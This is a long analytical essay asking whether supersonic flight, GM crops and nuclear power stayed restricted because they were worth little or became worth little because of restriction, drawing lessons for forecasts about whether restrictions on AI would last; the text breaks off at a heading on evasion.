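# Did restricted technologies stay restricted because they were worth little, or were they worth little because they were restricted?

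## The question and the terms it needs

Civil supersonic flight carries passengers or freight faster than sound. Genetically modified (GM) crops have new genes that developers inserted into their DNA, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or resist insects. Governments have restricted both technologies for decades. A 1973 United States rule bars civil aircraft from flying supersonically over land, and farmers in much of the European Union may not plant GM crops. Both technologies earn little where the restrictions apply. No airline has flown a supersonic airliner since Concorde retired in 2003, and European farmers buy very little GM seed.

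Two opposite explanations fit these facts. In one, the technologies were never worth much, so no company had enough at stake to get the restrictions lifted. In the other, the restrictions shut off the largest markets and investment went elsewhere, so the technologies became worth little. The two can also reinforce each other, because a business that earns little cannot pay for much lobbying.

The choice between these two explanations matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them rely on the demand-pull prediction that the more commercially valuable a technology is, the less likely a restriction on it is to last. An essay by the AI start-up Mechanize makes a similar argument. If the prediction holds, a law or treaty that slows AI will not last once enough money is at stake, and a forecaster can treat it as a short delay. Supersonic flight and GM crops look like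 counterexamples because the restrictions on them have lasted. A defender of the prediction can reply that these technologies were worth little anyway, but that reply works only if they would have been worth little without the restrictions.

### Restriction and value

A restriction is a law, an approval rule or a lasting refusal by buyers that keeps a technology out of some or all of its markets. The plainest kind is a formal ban. Ecuador's constitution has declared the country free of transgenic crops and seeds since 2008, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*. Withholding approval can also keep a technology off the market without a formal ban. India's GM regulator cleared an insect-resistant aubergine on scientific grounds, but a long moratorium has kept it out of farmers' fields.

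Refusal by buyers is harder to classify as either a restriction or a sign of low worth. Inf'OGM, a group critical of GM crops, observes that the few new GM crops that regulators have approved have not gained wide acceptance in the market. Buyers' refusal closes a market to a seed company just as a ban does, but it also reflects low demand, which in itself makes a product worth less.

"Value" can mean realized value, which is what a technology earns under the restriction actually in force, or potential value, which is what it would earn if the restriction were absent and people had been free to develop it. Suppose a seaside town bars an ice-cream van from the beachfront after complaints about its chimes. The owner sells in the back streets and takes $20,000 a year, which is the van's realized value. On the beachfront she would take $70,000 a year at first and perhaps $90,000 after some years,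 because steady sales would have paid for a better freezer and taught her what people buy. The $90,000 is the van's potential value. The last $20,000 of it comes from learning by doing, which is the fall in cost and rise in quality that come from building and using more of a thing.

Capturable value is the part of a technology's benefit that an identifiable firm or group can collect, and so has reason to lobby for. The owner might well attend a council meeting, because the beachfront takings would be hers. Bathers on a hot day would also have benefited, since they would have paid more than the asking price, but that benefit is spread over thousands of people, none of whom will attend a meeting to secure it.

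Suppose a councillor sees the $20,000 and concludes that the rule has survived because ice cream earns so little in this town. She has mistaken an effect of the rule for its cause, an error known as reverse causation. If the chimes also drive customers away, however, their noise is a common cause of both the low takings and the rule, and repeal would raise the takings by less than the owner hopes. Settling the question requires the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the restriction, all else equal. Account books record only realized value, but the demand-pull prediction, read carefully, concerns potential value that somebody can capture, because that is what a firm stands to gain from repeal.

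Cotton in India is an example of this gap. The country has not approved cotton that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, so companies cannot legally earn anything from selling it there. Yet The Tribune's *HTBt cotton* reports a study's estimate that unauthorised GM hybrids covered 24 to 30% of India's cotton acreage in 2025–26. The study also estimates that two or three glyphosate sprayings cost 750 to 850 rupees an acre, compared with 12,000 to 15,000 rupees for weeding by hand. Seed-industry associations commissioned the study and have an interest in its result, but even a much smaller share of the acreage would mean that many farmers want a product that earns no lawful revenue.

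A technology's private revenue can be smaller or larger than its benefit to society. Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, his colleague at the research group AI Impacts, in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, since retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He observes that much of the benefit of building more nuclear plants would come as better public health, which no particular company could bill for. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is still unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. A supersonic airline's revenue, by contrast, can exceed its benefit to society because fares don't reflect the noise that people under the flight path put up with.

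### Supersonic flight

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves along its whole length. As they travel, they merge into two abrupt changes of pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. This description comes from *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The boom follows the aircraft as long as it flies faster than sound, so everyone along the route hears it. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* cites a 1970 estimate that the affected strip was 40 to 60 miles wide. The estimate came from William Shurcliff, a physicist who campaigned against supersonic airliners.

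Supersonic test flights over American communities in the 1960s and 1970s provoked a strong public reaction. In 1973 the FAA adopted the overland ban, now section 91.817 of its regulations, which bars civil flight above Mach 1 (the speed of sound) over land without special authorization. The agency said then that it did not object to speed itself. It limited speed because researchers could not name an acceptable level of sonic boom and nobody could reliably control or monitor booms in flight. Special authorizations are for research and testing, so a scheduled airline cannot operate under them. Under a 1978 rule, booms from aircraft flying to or from US airports may not reach American soil, even when the aircraft are offshore.

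Concorde, the British-French airliner, began carrying paying passengers in January 1976. It cruised at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. The overland ban confined it mostly to ocean routes, and Popular Science notes that only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, ever flew it. Its planned American rival never entered service because Congress cut off funding in 1971, two years before the ban.

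The 1973 ban may end soon, but it remains in force until the FAA finishes a new rule. Under an executive order of June 2025, the agency has proposed replacing the speed limit with a noise limit, which would allow a boom to add no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at the surface. Concorde's boom added about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly eighteen times that limit, so an aircraft like Concorde still could not fly at supersonic speed over land. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the comment period closed on August 17, 2026. The FAA's page *Supersonic Flight* lists mid-2027 as the target for finishing this rule and a companion rule on noise thresholds.

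### Genetically modified crops

Farmers began planting GM crops commercially in the mid-1990s. In 2025 the crops covered a record 216 million hectares, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. In 2024 half of the area was soybean, about a third was maize, and nearly all the rest was cotton and canola. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada had 85% of that area. China's GM area is much smaller but grew by 79% in 2025, as farmers took up newly approved maize and soybean.

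A government can forbid its own farmers to plant a GM crop and still let traders import the same crop from abroad. This happens on a large scale in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) lets a member state restrict or prohibit cultivation on its territory, even where the Union has authorized the seed for sale, as Winter (2016) explains in *Cultivation Restrictions for Genetically Modified Plants*. Nineteen member states promptly demanded a prohibition on planting MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, in all or part of their territory, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). MON 810 was the only GM crop that anyone in the Union could plant, but about 58 GM products were cleared for import, mainly for cattle feed, according to AFP's *EU agrees opt-out deal for GMO imports* (2015).

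Other countries restrict different activities. Chile lets farmers plant GM crops only to produce seed for export, but does not limit imports of GM food and feed. Venezuela banned GM crops in 2015, including research on them, but imports GM soybean and maize. India's arrangement is nearly the reverse of Europe's. Its farmers plant insect-resistant GM cotton on more than 95% of the country's cotton area, while the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, claimed in November 2026 that India had never allowed imports of GM products (The New Indian Express, *India has never allowed import of GM products*, 2026).

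Of all the approvals that governments granted between 1992 and 2024, 74% were for import and 26% for cultivation, according to *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology* by de Grazia, Rada and Graff. The two kinds of ban also cost different people money. A ban on cultivation costs the seed company its sales to one country's farmers. A ban on import can have effects beyond the country that imposes it, because farmers abroad who depend on exports may decide against a crop that their own government allows.

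### Why the uneven rules help

Neither technology has stalled everywhere. GM crops dominate the fields of some countries and are absent from those of their neighbours, and supersonic airliners could still fly ocean routes, which the overland ban did not cover. If a worldwide ban had stopped each technology at the outset, we could only guess at its potential value. Because the restrictions varied by place, we can partly answer the question by looking at what each technology earned where it was legal and asking how much of that would carry over to places that restricted it.

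The carrying over is difficult because the cases differ in more than law. Demand for ocean crossings differs from demand for flights between New York and Los Angeles. A manufacturer must also recover the cost of designing an aircraft from all its routes, so a ban over land can damage the business over the sea. Countries that rejected GM crops may have different tastes, or fewer of the pests that the seed protects against. De Grazia and colleagues suggest, using the European Union as their example, that cultural attitudes to food may shape both the demand for GM crops and the rules on them. Those attitudes would then be a common cause, as in the example of the van's chimes. GM crops should still give a firmer answer than supersonic travel, because dozens of governments have made different choices about the same few plants, while nearly all the commercial evidence on supersonic travel comes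 from one model of aircraft.

### Choosing cases by the value forgone

AI Impacts has approached the demand-pull prediction by collecting valuable technologies that people declined to pursue. Its researchers want to know how attitudes to potentially dangerous AI might affect the course of AI development. Their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which an actor "might have expected to capture substantial value" from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor, such as risks to strangers. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. For each case they choose to study, they record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance.

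AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated. The estimated loss from not pursuing geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. For nuclear power in the countries that resisted it, the estimate is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. For vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, it is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the covid pandemic. A second list, of plausible cases the group has not investigated, includes "GMOs, in some countries". Supersonic flight is on neither list.

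The value forgone by restricting a technology is its potential value minus its realized value, and nobody has observed the potential value. In the case of nuclear power, Korzekwa writes that safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold, and that building fewer plants slowed the learning that would have made them cheaper. A country that rejects reactors may give up rather little at their current price, but it gives up a great deal at the price they might have reached under lighter rules. Anyone who estimates the loss must therefore assume how much of the high cost the restriction caused, which is the question in dispute.

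Because the collection includes only technologies that somebody held back from, it can show that a restriction sometimes outlasts a large incentive, but not how often. It may also miss some of the most effective restrictions, since a technology that never reached the market leaves few sales figures or disappointed investors to suggest that anything valuable was lost. Korzekwa's main doubt is about how much of the benefit any decision-maker could have captured. The benefits at stake in his three cases ran to hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but he could not tell whether the incentive for any actual decision-maker was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion.

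## How restriction and low value can each produce the other

A technology could end up both restricted and unprofitable in four ways. Low value may sustain the restriction, because nobody would gain enough from repeal to fight for it. The restriction may lower the value, because it closes markets and deters investors. A third factor may cause both, as the sonic boom would if it made supersonic flights hard to sell as well as unpleasant for people on the ground. Or low value and restriction may reinforce each other, as when a restriction shrinks an industry until it is too weak to get the restriction lifted.

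More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. Low value alone can explain why a restriction lasts, but it is seldom why officials imposed the restriction. They usually act because they fear harm.

### Why low value lets a restriction last

Getting a rule repealed means paying for lawyers, safety studies and years of hearings, and a company will do so only if it expects to gain more than it spends.

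Officials also have reasons to leave a rule alone. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa of AI Impacts observes that regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit when it goes well. Nobody holds them to account for refusing something good. A restriction can therefore survive even when repeal would benefit someone, unless the gain is large enough for a company to push hard against that reluctance.

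Close substitutes reduce the gain from lifting a restriction. A company that wins repeal gains only its product's advantage over the next best one, which may be worth far less than the product's sales. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, Jeffrey Heninger assumes that lighter rules in the United States could make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal, and about as cheap as electricity from natural gas. If reactors then replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, the saving would be $16 billion a year. If they replaced gas, there would be almost no saving. Between 2010 and 2022, coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20%, while gas's share rose from 24% to 40%. The financial reward for relaxing the nuclear rules therefore shrank in those years, even if the rules did not change.

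Heninger also estimates that switching from coal would prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year from air pollution and about $30 billion a year in climate damage, but a power company could not capture the value of either benefit. Even the $16 billion would not all go to reactor owners, since competition or price regulation would pass some of it on to customers.

### How a restriction lowers value

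A restriction can make a technology unprofitable to develop because it reduces revenue but leaves most of the fixed costs. A developer pays for design, testing and approval before the first sale, and these costs are much the same whether the product will be sold everywhere or in only a few places. Suppose a machine costs $1 billion to develop and would bring in $3 billion, after production costs, from a worldwide market. If a restriction closes four-fifths of that market, the remaining $600 million does not cover the development cost, and no sensible firm will build the machine. Customers in the open fifth of the market then go without it too, even though their governments allow it.

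**Learning by doing.** Costs often fall fairly predictably with cumulative production, as AI Impacts notes for solar and wind power. If a restriction keeps production low, the price stays high, and people who might have bought a cheaper later version never get the chance. How much this matters depends on the technology, and nuclear power is a difficult example.

Firms should also do less research when they expect a smaller market. This is hard to show from sales figures, because a good product creates a large market for itself. If sales and invention are correlated, either could be causing the other, as with restriction and low value.

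*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoided the problem by using demographic change to study the American drug industry. As the baby-boom generation aged, the market grew for drugs that middle-aged people use and shrank for drugs that young people use. Drug companies had almost no influence over the population's age, so it could serve as an external cause of changes in market size.

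The two economists sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories. They used household surveys from 1996 to 1998 to calculate what share of income people of each age spent on each category. They then held these shares fixed and let only each age group's total income change between 1970 and 2000, through changes in the group's size or its members' earnings. Their measure of each category's potential market therefore changed with the population and not with the price or quality of the drugs. They compared this measure with the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in each five-year period.

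When the potential market for a drug category was 1% larger, 3.82% more new non-generic drugs entered it (standard error 1.15). The increase was 3.54% (standard error 1.19) for the 442 drugs that contained an active ingredient new to the American market, which are a better measure of real invention.

Acemoglu and Linn found in a separate survey of doctors that actual drug use rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market. This plausibly explains why the number of new drugs also rose by 4%, since that is roughly in proportion to actual use. If the same held for larger changes, a restriction that halved actual use in a market would halve the number of new products that firms developed for it.

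When Acemoglu and Linn gave small drug categories the same weight as large ones, the estimate for all non-generic drugs fell to 1.81 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although the estimate for new ingredients held up. Their study is also much weaker evidence about the total amount of research than about how research moves from one kind of drug to another. That second limit matters less here, because the worry about a restricted technology is that its researchers will move to other work, as seed companies may have done when they abandoned GM crops. A larger problem is that populations age gradually, whereas a ban can close most of a market at once, so the study is better evidence for the direction of a ban's effect than for its size.

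New drug ingredients responded most strongly to the size of the market five years ahead, and drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that drug research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years in advance. If other industries behave similarly, the expectation of a ban could reduce research before the ban exists, and new products might not appear for a decade or more after repeal.

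**Stigma.** A restriction can also make a technology disreputable, so that people avoid it even where it is legal. Geoengineering shows how this stigma can reinforce itself. Opponents of even small experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing because opposition has prevented the research. The taboo weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. Interest may have been growing anyway, but so large a rise suggests that many scientists had been holding back to protect their reputations.

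Once companies have left a field, no one's business depends on repeal. Former staff find other work and suppliers find other customers. Even a newcomer who believes in the technology has less reason to campaign, because repeal would help every rival equally, including those who contributed nothing. The loss of these companies connects the two directions of causation, because the restriction has removed the lobby that might have ended it.

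### A small model of the feedback

The numbers in this model are invented, and its only purpose is to illustrate the feedback. Let V be a technology's potential value, counted before fixed costs. Let m be the share of the market that the restriction leaves open, and let F be the fixed cost of developing the technology, which is 2. Then

earnings = mV − F

Firms enter the business only if earnings are above zero. If earnings exceed 3, firms have enough at stake to overturn the restriction or stop a government from imposing one. The threshold of 3 represents the cost of campaigning against a restriction and the reluctance of officials.

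Compare a strong technology, with V = 10, and a weak one, with V = 4.

| Share of market open (m) | Strong technology (V = 10) | Weak technology (V = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.5: no firm enters | −1.4: no firm enters |
| 0.4 | 2: firms enter, restriction lasts | −0.4: no firm enters |
| 0.6 | 4: firms overturn the restriction | 0.4: firms enter, restriction lasts |
| 1 | 8: firms could block any restriction | 2: firms could not block a restriction |

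When the restriction leaves only 15% of the market open, nobody builds either technology, so neither has sales or lobbyists and both look worthless. In an open market they would earn 8 and 2, so only the strong one would have had the means to overcome the restriction. An observer who sees only the top row cannot tell which technology is the strong one.

A partial restriction can mislead in a different way. With 40% of its market open, the strong technology earns 2, the same as the weak one earns with no restriction. Someone comparing their accounts would conclude that the two were equally valuable.

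The outcome for the strong technology also depends heavily on what happened first. If its firms were already earning 8 when somebody proposed the restriction, they would defeat the proposal. If the restriction came before the firms existed and closed 85% of the market, they would never form. The same technology, with the same potential value, can therefore end up free in one country and restricted in another because of timing. Timing doesn't help the weak technology, because even an open market leaves it below the 3 it would need.

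Lost learning makes the trap harder to escape, because the strong technology could take in its full 10 only after years of production. Suppose that, after decades without production, its first version could take in only 4 in an open market. Repeal would then bring its makers 2 at the start, no more than the weak technology would earn. A company that needed a quick return would not campaign for repeal, even though the restriction had caused the poor prospects.

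The model's most doubtful assumption is that firms fight the restriction using only their current earnings. An investor who could foresee earnings of 8 after repeal might spend much of that sum to secure repeal, and the restriction would then fall even with 15% of the market open. This is the best argument for the demand-pull prediction, but it requires investors who can estimate the value of something nobody has built, wait for the return, and prevent competitors from taking too much of the gain. A very large potential value makes all of this easier, but the model cannot be used to determine how large it must be.

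Some restrictions stay in place even when they are thought to be very expensive. According to the AI Impacts case study, the government Italians elected in 2008 wanted to bring back nuclear power and estimated that abandoning it had cost more than €50 billion. The government began to plan new reactors, but in 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan, 94% of voters in a referendum rejected the plan.

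### Nuclear power and lost learning

AI Impacts uses nuclear power as its main evidence that limits on deploying a technology also inhibit its development. In Korzekwa's account, reactors at first became cheaper in the usual way, with each doubling of total capacity cutting the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition slowed this progress by limiting both the number of plants and small experiments with new designs.

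According to this account, safety rules made plants more expensive, and building fewer plants then kept them expensive. The evidence for the first claim is much better, although Korzekwa's tenfold figure for the United States is probably too high. It seems to come from the group's own case study, in which Heninger writes that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as reactors begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. He attributes this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator, and above all to rules that changed while plants were under construction. Brian Potter, one of the writers he relies on, says in an article for the Institute for Progress that commercial plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less, in 2010 dollars, and that plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. But Potter's figure is for the whole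 increase in cost, so it measures the effect of regulation only if nothing else made plants more expensive.

Some writers come close to saying so. The economist John Cochrane (2021) concludes that "Regulation killed this industry" and points to South Korea, where costs did not rise as sharply as they did in the United States.

#### Comparing countries

The international comparison comes largely from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, in which Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) studied 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. They used overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant were built overnight. Costs rose much faster in the United States than in most of the other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

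Their data also provide a fairly direct sign that regulation mattered. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and new safety requirements followed. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports from the data that plants under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had median overnight costs 2.8 times as high as earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Builders had to redo work that had met the old rules, and the overnight figures leave out the extra interest they paid while they did so. The increase in overnight costs is very large, but far short of tenfold. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the paper by the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where two of its authors worked, notes that St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, though it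 was the second-to-last American reactor of that era to be completed. Its builder had the same regulator as the others, so management and local conditions must explain some of the difference.

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), who had earlier studied American and French reactor costs, object strongly to the paper. They argue that leaving out interest hides much of the true cost of a plant that takes a decade to build. They also point out that South Korea is the only country in the paper's own graphs where costs appear to fall in the modern era. The Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent auditor has checked them. In almost every other country, costs rose from the 1970s onwards.

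Koomey and colleagues accept that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident raised costs, partly through stricter regulation. They deny that it was the main reason for the nuclear industry's decline, since 40% of American nuclear project cancellations came before it. Electricity demand was already growing less reliably and competition was changing. This is evidence that the accident wasn't the main cause, but weaker evidence that regulation in general wasn't, because American rules were already getting stricter before 1979.

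The dispute over South Korea matters for the learning claim because the country is the best example of one that kept building reactors and saw them get cheaper. Even if the figures are right, there are other possible reasons its costs fell. South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors, which let it skip the expensive early demonstration plants, and a single company designs, builds and runs all its reactors. It may have had better conditions for learning than the United States would have had under any rules.

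#### What made American plants expensive

The most detailed study of the American cost increase is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first tested whether American builders had lowered their costs with experience. They used the learning rate, which is the percentage by which the cost of a plant falls each time the total capacity built so far doubles. Official projections for nuclear power usually assume a rate between 1% and 10%. Across 107 American plants the rate was −115%, so the cost of a plant rose to 2.15 times its previous level with each doubling.

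Such an average could hide progress on particular designs, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs that American companies had built most often. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

This is a serious problem for the claim that too little building prevented learning. American costs were rising fastest while companies were still completing many plants. One defence is that builders did learn, but new rules added costs faster than experience could remove them. The paper offers some support for this. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings, made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987, while the reactor design under study stayed the same. A 1988 account from the government database behind these figures describes multiplying safety regulations, constant redesign to meet new requirements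 and the resulting low morale. If that account is right, restriction harmed learning by making each plant different from the last. The AI Impacts essay describes a slightly different mechanism, in which restriction harms learning by reducing the number of plants built.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked more closely at the containment building, an airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They linked about a third of the increase to prescriptive safety requirements. The rest came from engineering redesign, falling productivity on site, and other causes. In a survey at six plants, workers blamed more than a quarter of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools, shortages that are hard to attribute to safety rules.

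Direct containment costs were only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so the one-third share may not hold for the rest of the cost. The researchers also admit that safety concerns probably influenced the redesigns and the poor productivity, which they counted separately. For both reasons, the true share could well be higher, particularly among the indirect costs. If a third did apply to the ninefold increase in Potter's figures, safety rules would have added roughly two to three times the original cost of a plant. Korzekwa's tenfold figure implies that they added nine times the original cost.

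Together, the studies suggest that regulation was a substantial cause, perhaps the largest, of high American reactor costs, but they do not support the claim that it raised costs tenfold. They give even less support to the idea that the United States would have cheap reactors today if it had simply built more of them.

Koomey and colleagues suggest why nuclear power may be unusual. Workers build a reactor on site over several years to suit local conditions, while factories make solar panels by the million. Manufacturing at that scale has produced far greater gains than making a single unit larger. How much learning a restriction prevents may therefore depend on how a product is made. Airliners are also made on a production line, though in much smaller numbers than solar panels, so the American nuclear record may understate the effect of restricting aircraft.

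#### Development and demand from outside

Reactor design gives some support to the broader claim about development. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that American regulation seems to have slowed nuclear research worldwide, because industries tend to innovate in a few places and do not simply move when one becomes hostile. Countries that build reactors today still use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for instance, follows the design of one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. But old types can persist because they work well, and development did not stop altogether. Westinghouse's AP1000, the only design under construction in the United States in 2017, has a newer cooling system that relies less on operators in an emergency. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that this improvement needed thicker structures and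 made the containment more expensive.

The nuclear industry may now be getting the wealthy supporters it lacked. AI companies are pressing for faster deployment of nuclear power and hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts from it by 2028, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which is critical of the campaign. That date is unrealistic because reactors often take 10 to 20 years to develop. Still, the small model above left out the possibility that customers who are rich for other reasons may lobby for a restricted industry that cannot afford to.

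A large American building programme would also test the claim that reactors get cheaper as builders gain experience. The US Department of Energy estimates that a well-run first plant of an advanced design would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt, and that costs might have to fall to about $3,600 before companies would build such plants in large numbers. Pielke reports that the department thinks it could take 10 to 20 reactors to reach the lowest cost. Companies made similar assumptions about earlier designs, but the later plants cost more.

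## What evidence can separate cause from effect

We would expect to see a long list of restricted technologies that earn little whether low value kept the restrictions in place or the restrictions kept earnings low. Two problems prevent such a list from showing which explanation is right, and adding more cases solves neither.

### Why a longer list does not help

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they turned out a certain way and then looking for the cause in what they have in common. Someone who lists only restricted, low-earning technologies leaves out the valuable ones whose restrictions ended and the low-earning ones that were never restricted. Without those cases, no one can tell whether low earners stay restricted more often than high earners do.

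Studying only successful cases can suggest a cause that a wider comparison does not support. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) gives an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies were growing fast. All five governments kept tight control of workers, so the scholars concluded that suppressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for the harshest repression, and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Once she included slow-growing countries, the scores accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. She accepts that so simple a comparison cannot prove the theory false, but the five successes had supplied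 "only half the information needed".

*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, observes that researchers also disagree about which cases to compare. The natural group for testing the demand-pull prediction is every technology that somebody seriously tried to restrict. We would learn little about whether money defeats restrictions by adding thousands of uncontroversial products.

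Even a complete set of cases would leave the problem of simultaneity, which arises when two things each help to determine the other. For restriction and value, a simple version is

value = P − b × strictness

strictness = H − c × value

Suppose restrictions do no commercial damage. Technologies worth little would still face strict rules, because nobody defends them. Now suppose instead that money has no influence on officials, and strict rules reduce what technologies earn. In both cases, the technologies under the strictest rules would tend to earn the least. Studying a thousand technologies instead of ten would measure that pattern more precisely, but it would not show how much restrictions reduce a technology's value or how much that value softens the restrictions.

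### Five tests

Progress requires evidence that would look different depending on which of the two directions is at work.

| Test | If the value was low anyway | If the restriction lowered the value | What can spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Sales and investment were poor before the restriction | They held up until the restriction and then fell | Investors expected the restriction and left early |
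| Places or uses left open | The technology earns little there too | It does well there | Open and closed markets share one development cost |
| Models run with and without the restriction | The product loses money in both runs | It makes money once the restriction is gone | The modeller keeps a product designed for the restricted market |
| Evasion | Few people bother to break the rule | Many people pay extra or take risks to break it | Evasion shows that some people want the product, but not how large a legal market would be |
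| Repeal | Earnings hardly change | Earnings rise | A rise in value brought about the repeal, or lost skills do not return |

#### Order of events

If investors see a ban coming, they may leave before it arrives. Their departure then looks like evidence that the technology was already failing, even though they left because they expected the ban.

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied American states that capped punitive damages, the sums courts add to compensation to punish a wrongdoer. The supply of doctors in these states rose well before the caps took effect. The states may have acted because of that rise or something connected with it, or doctors may have been responding early to a reform that newspapers had discussed for years. When Malani and Reif ignored anticipation, they estimated that the caps raised the supply of doctors by 1.1%. When they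 allowed for it, they estimated an increase of 1.5 to 2.6% after adoption, with a further effect of 0.9 to 1.9% in each of the two years before. They offer no test that sharply separates the two explanations.

Anticipating a rule can also have the opposite effect from the rule itself. Malani and Reif mention landowners who killed endangered animals on their property because they expected a law against developing the animals' habitat. A manufacturer that expected a ban might likewise rush to sell its stock, which would make its last years before the ban look unusually good.

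*Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) usefully treats the decision to impose a rule and the rule's entry into force as separate events, each with its own effects. For a restricted technology, the important date may be even earlier, when investors first took the threat of restriction seriously. Letters and board minutes that give investors' reasons for leaving may therefore be better evidence than the dates alone.

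#### Places or uses left open

Comparing open markets with closed ones works well if the restriction affects only the closed markets. It fails if both depend on the same product and developing it required revenue from the closed markets.

Suppose a ban costs sellers $80 million in the markets it closes and $30 million in open markets, because firms cancel an improved version that they would have sold everywhere. If the two groups of markets would otherwise have earned the same, comparing them shows a gap of $50 million, although the ban did $110 million of damage. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) gives the general rule that when a policy also affects the places used for comparison, the comparison subtracts that effect from the estimate. Choosing the restricted places by lottery would not fix this, according to earlier work described in *Identifying Treatment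 and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026).

After Prohibition, the nationwide American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, some counties allowed sales and others did not. VoxEU's *Legalise it* reports that infant mortality rose equally in counties that allowed alcohol and in neighbouring counties that stayed dry, probably in part because people crossed the border to drink. Anyone who compared only those neighbours would have concluded that repeal had no effect on infant deaths.

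Researchers who know the direction of a ban's spillover into open markets can sometimes treat their estimate as a lower bound, as several studies cited in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) do. When markets share a development cost, a ban in one usually leaves the others worse off than they would have been, so comparing them understates the ban's damage. But sellers shut out of one country may also try harder in another, which would make the ban look more damaging than it was.

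How much a shared cost matters depends on how strongly development responds to market size, and estimates for drugs differ widely. Acemoglu and Linn report 4 to 6% more new drugs, including generics, for each 1% increase in the potential market. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* reports a much weaker response, with 2.5% more new treatments for a 10% increase. It tries to remove reverse causation by using deaths from the relevant diseases and national income to predict market size. At this weaker rate, halving a market would prevent about 16% of new products, compared with 50% if new products fell in proportion to the market.

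#### Models with and without the restriction

An economist can estimate how much buyers would pay and how much production would cost, then calculate profits with and without the restriction. The answer depends heavily on what firms can change in the model.

*Trucks without Bailouts* (Wollmann 2018) examines what would have happened to the American commercial vehicle market if the government had not rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009. If both had closed and the surviving firms had kept selling the same models, markups (the margins of price over cost) would have risen by more than 70% on the worst-affected trucks, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Antitrust Regulators Underestimate Competition*. When Wollmann let rivals introduce new trucks, the rise was only 10 to 20%. Volvo, for example, sold big trucks in the United States but no flatbed construction trucks, and it might have started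 making them if two of the main suppliers had gone.

A restricted technology raises the same difficulty. Its makers designed the existing product for the few markets open to them, so a model that lifts the restriction but keeps the old product will probably understate the gain from repeal. A model that lets the design change could overstate the gain, because an enthusiast can assume a cheap product with no faults. Wollmann could limit this risk because firms had introduced many trucks, which let him estimate what it cost them to introduce a new one, but there are no comparable records for a machine that no firm has built.

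#### Evasion

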